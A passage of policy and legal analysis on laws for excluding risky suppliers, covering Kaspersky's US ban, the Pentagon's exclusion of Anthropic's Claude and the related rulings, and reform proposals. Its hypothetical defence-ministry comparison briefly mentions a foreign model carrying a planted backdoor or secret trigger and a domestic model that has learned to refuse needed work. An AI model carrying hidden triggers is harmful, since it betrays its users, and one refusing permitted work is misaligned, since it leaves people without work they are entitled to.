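### Kaspersky's offers

In 2018 Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich where governments could inspect its source code, and it began moving customers' data to Switzerland. By 2024, Swiss servers stored and processed the threat data from its North American users. The US Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in its decision to ban sales of the company's antivirus software there. Kaspersky had also proposed changes to its American operations and staff.

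The bureau found these measures insufficient, mainly because employees in Russia would still have had access to Kaspersky's systems after the data was moved, and the company did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service. Kaspersky replied that its Russian staff could see only data that did not identify anyone. The bureau answered that this was an internal policy, which Kaspersky's managers could change at any time. It added that the software collected data such as device identifiers and locations, which could identify users.

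Code review would not have solved the problem either. Most of the software's development still took place outside the United States, and an antivirus company can do harm without writing any malicious code. The bureau pointed out that Kaspersky could withhold an update from chosen customers, leaving them open to a new virus, or tell Russian hackers which computers were running a program with a flaw that only Kaspersky knew about.

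These are good reasons, but the bureau also set a very high standard. It objected that none of Kaspersky's technical proposals was "completely effective", which is true of almost any security measure. The bureau's detailed answers to the proposals are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't judge how much risk would have remained. By the bureau's reasoning, Kaspersky would have had to cut its American business off from Russia entirely, and so from many of the engineers who made the product worth buying.

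### The duty to consider "less intrusive measures"

Before excluding a supplier under section 3252 or FASCSA, an official must find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Neither law lists such measures or sets out how thoroughly the official must consider them. Under section 3252, the secretary must also send Congress a discussion of the alternatives and why they would not work.

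Judge Lin found that none of the six identical notices Hegseth had sent to congressional committees mentioned a less restrictive alternative. Michael later told the court that the department had considered such alternatives, but he did not name any. Lin inferred that Hegseth had never made the reasoned decision the law requires. The government called the omission harmless, but she thought that Hegseth or Congress might have acted differently with fuller information.

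The Pentagon had several alternatives to discuss. It was already testing each version of Claude and running it without giving Anthropic access, so it would have had to explain why that was not enough. It could also have stopped buying Claude. Its objection that Claude would still arrive through subcontractors is stronger than Lin allowed, because the rule she suggested as a remedy limits subcontracts only with companies that are already debarred, suspended or facing debarment, and it exempts off-the-shelf products, which might include Claude. A clause requiring contractors to keep Claude out of particular systems would have been a more convincing alternative.

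The judges at the D.C. Circuit hearing also asked whether the Pentagon had gentler ways to end the relationship, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. They upheld the FASCSA exclusion anyway. The two laws use the same words, but the requirement has helped defeat only one of Hegseth's two findings.

### Two models that need different measures

Suppose a defence ministry wants a model to plan deliveries of food and fuel to its bases. It is considering an open-weight model from a country it regards as hostile and a closed model from a domestic developer that forbids its use in autonomous weapons.

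The ministry worries that the foreign state made the foreign model's developer plant something in it before the release. No hostile state is involved with the domestic model, but the ministry worries that its developer will object to a mission, or that the model has learned to refuse something the ministry needs.

| Measure | Foreign open-weight model | Domestic model with a usage restriction |
|---|---|---|
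| Testing | Essential, to look for hijacking and hidden bias | Useful, mainly to find out what it refuses |
| Several suppliers | Less urgent, as nobody can withdraw the copy | Essential, in case of a dispute |
| Guaranteed service | Usually impossible, as there is no contract with the developer | Useful, especially a right to keep the tested version |
| Government servers | Essential, to keep the bases' locations secret | Useful against a shut-off, but not against learned refusals |
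| Low-risk systems only | Sensible, because tests can miss a secret cue | Needed only to keep it out of weapons |
| Buying elsewhere | Sensible if another model is as good | Necessary if the ministry wants one model for everything |
| Temporary ban | Reasonable until the tests are finished | Hard to justify |

Delivery planning does not involve autonomous weapons, so the domestic developer's restriction should rarely matter here. The ministry could use that developer's model with a tested backup. It could also use the foreign model, but only on isolated servers and with someone checking the plans, and these precautions might cost more than the ministry saves by downloading the model for free.

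### Proposals to change the law

No bill to narrow section 3252 or FASCSA seems to have become prominent in 2026. Critics of the Anthropic exclusion have mostly asked the courts to read FASCSA more narrowly. CCIA argues that the September ruling turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement". If the full D.C. Circuit lets the ruling stand, Congress could still adopt Judge Henderson's reading by amending the statute to require ill intent.

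One objection to requiring ill intent is that a component can fail soldiers whatever its maker intended. A law that required ill intent from the supplier might also miss an honest company that a foreign state had forced to help, a concern that was much of the case against Kaspersky. Section 3252 avoids this second problem by defining the risk by what "an adversary" might do, and the adversary need not be the supplier. Congress could add the word "adversary" to FASCSA, preferably with a definition.

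A smaller change would be to bar the official who negotiates with a supplier from also assessing its risk. Michael did both with Anthropic. Congress could restore the rule it dropped in December 2024, under which the Pentagon's intelligence chief made the assessment. The Pentagon would probably object that its intelligence staff know less about AI than Michael's office does, but the staff could ask his office for technical advice and still reach their own conclusion.

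Congress could also require agencies to tell the supplier why they rejected each milder measure, so that the supplier could correct factual mistakes. This would take time, and some reasons would reveal classified information, so the law would need exceptions for emergencies and classified material. Officials might then claim an emergency whenever they wanted to avoid giving their reasons.

The European Commission's January 2026 proposal would make restrictions on high-risk telecoms suppliers compulsory, leaving governments less room for milder measures. A common rule would stop one country's weak network from endangering its neighbours. But a government that had managed the risk with inspections or partial limits, as Britain tried to do, would still have to exclude the supplier from key parts of its networks.
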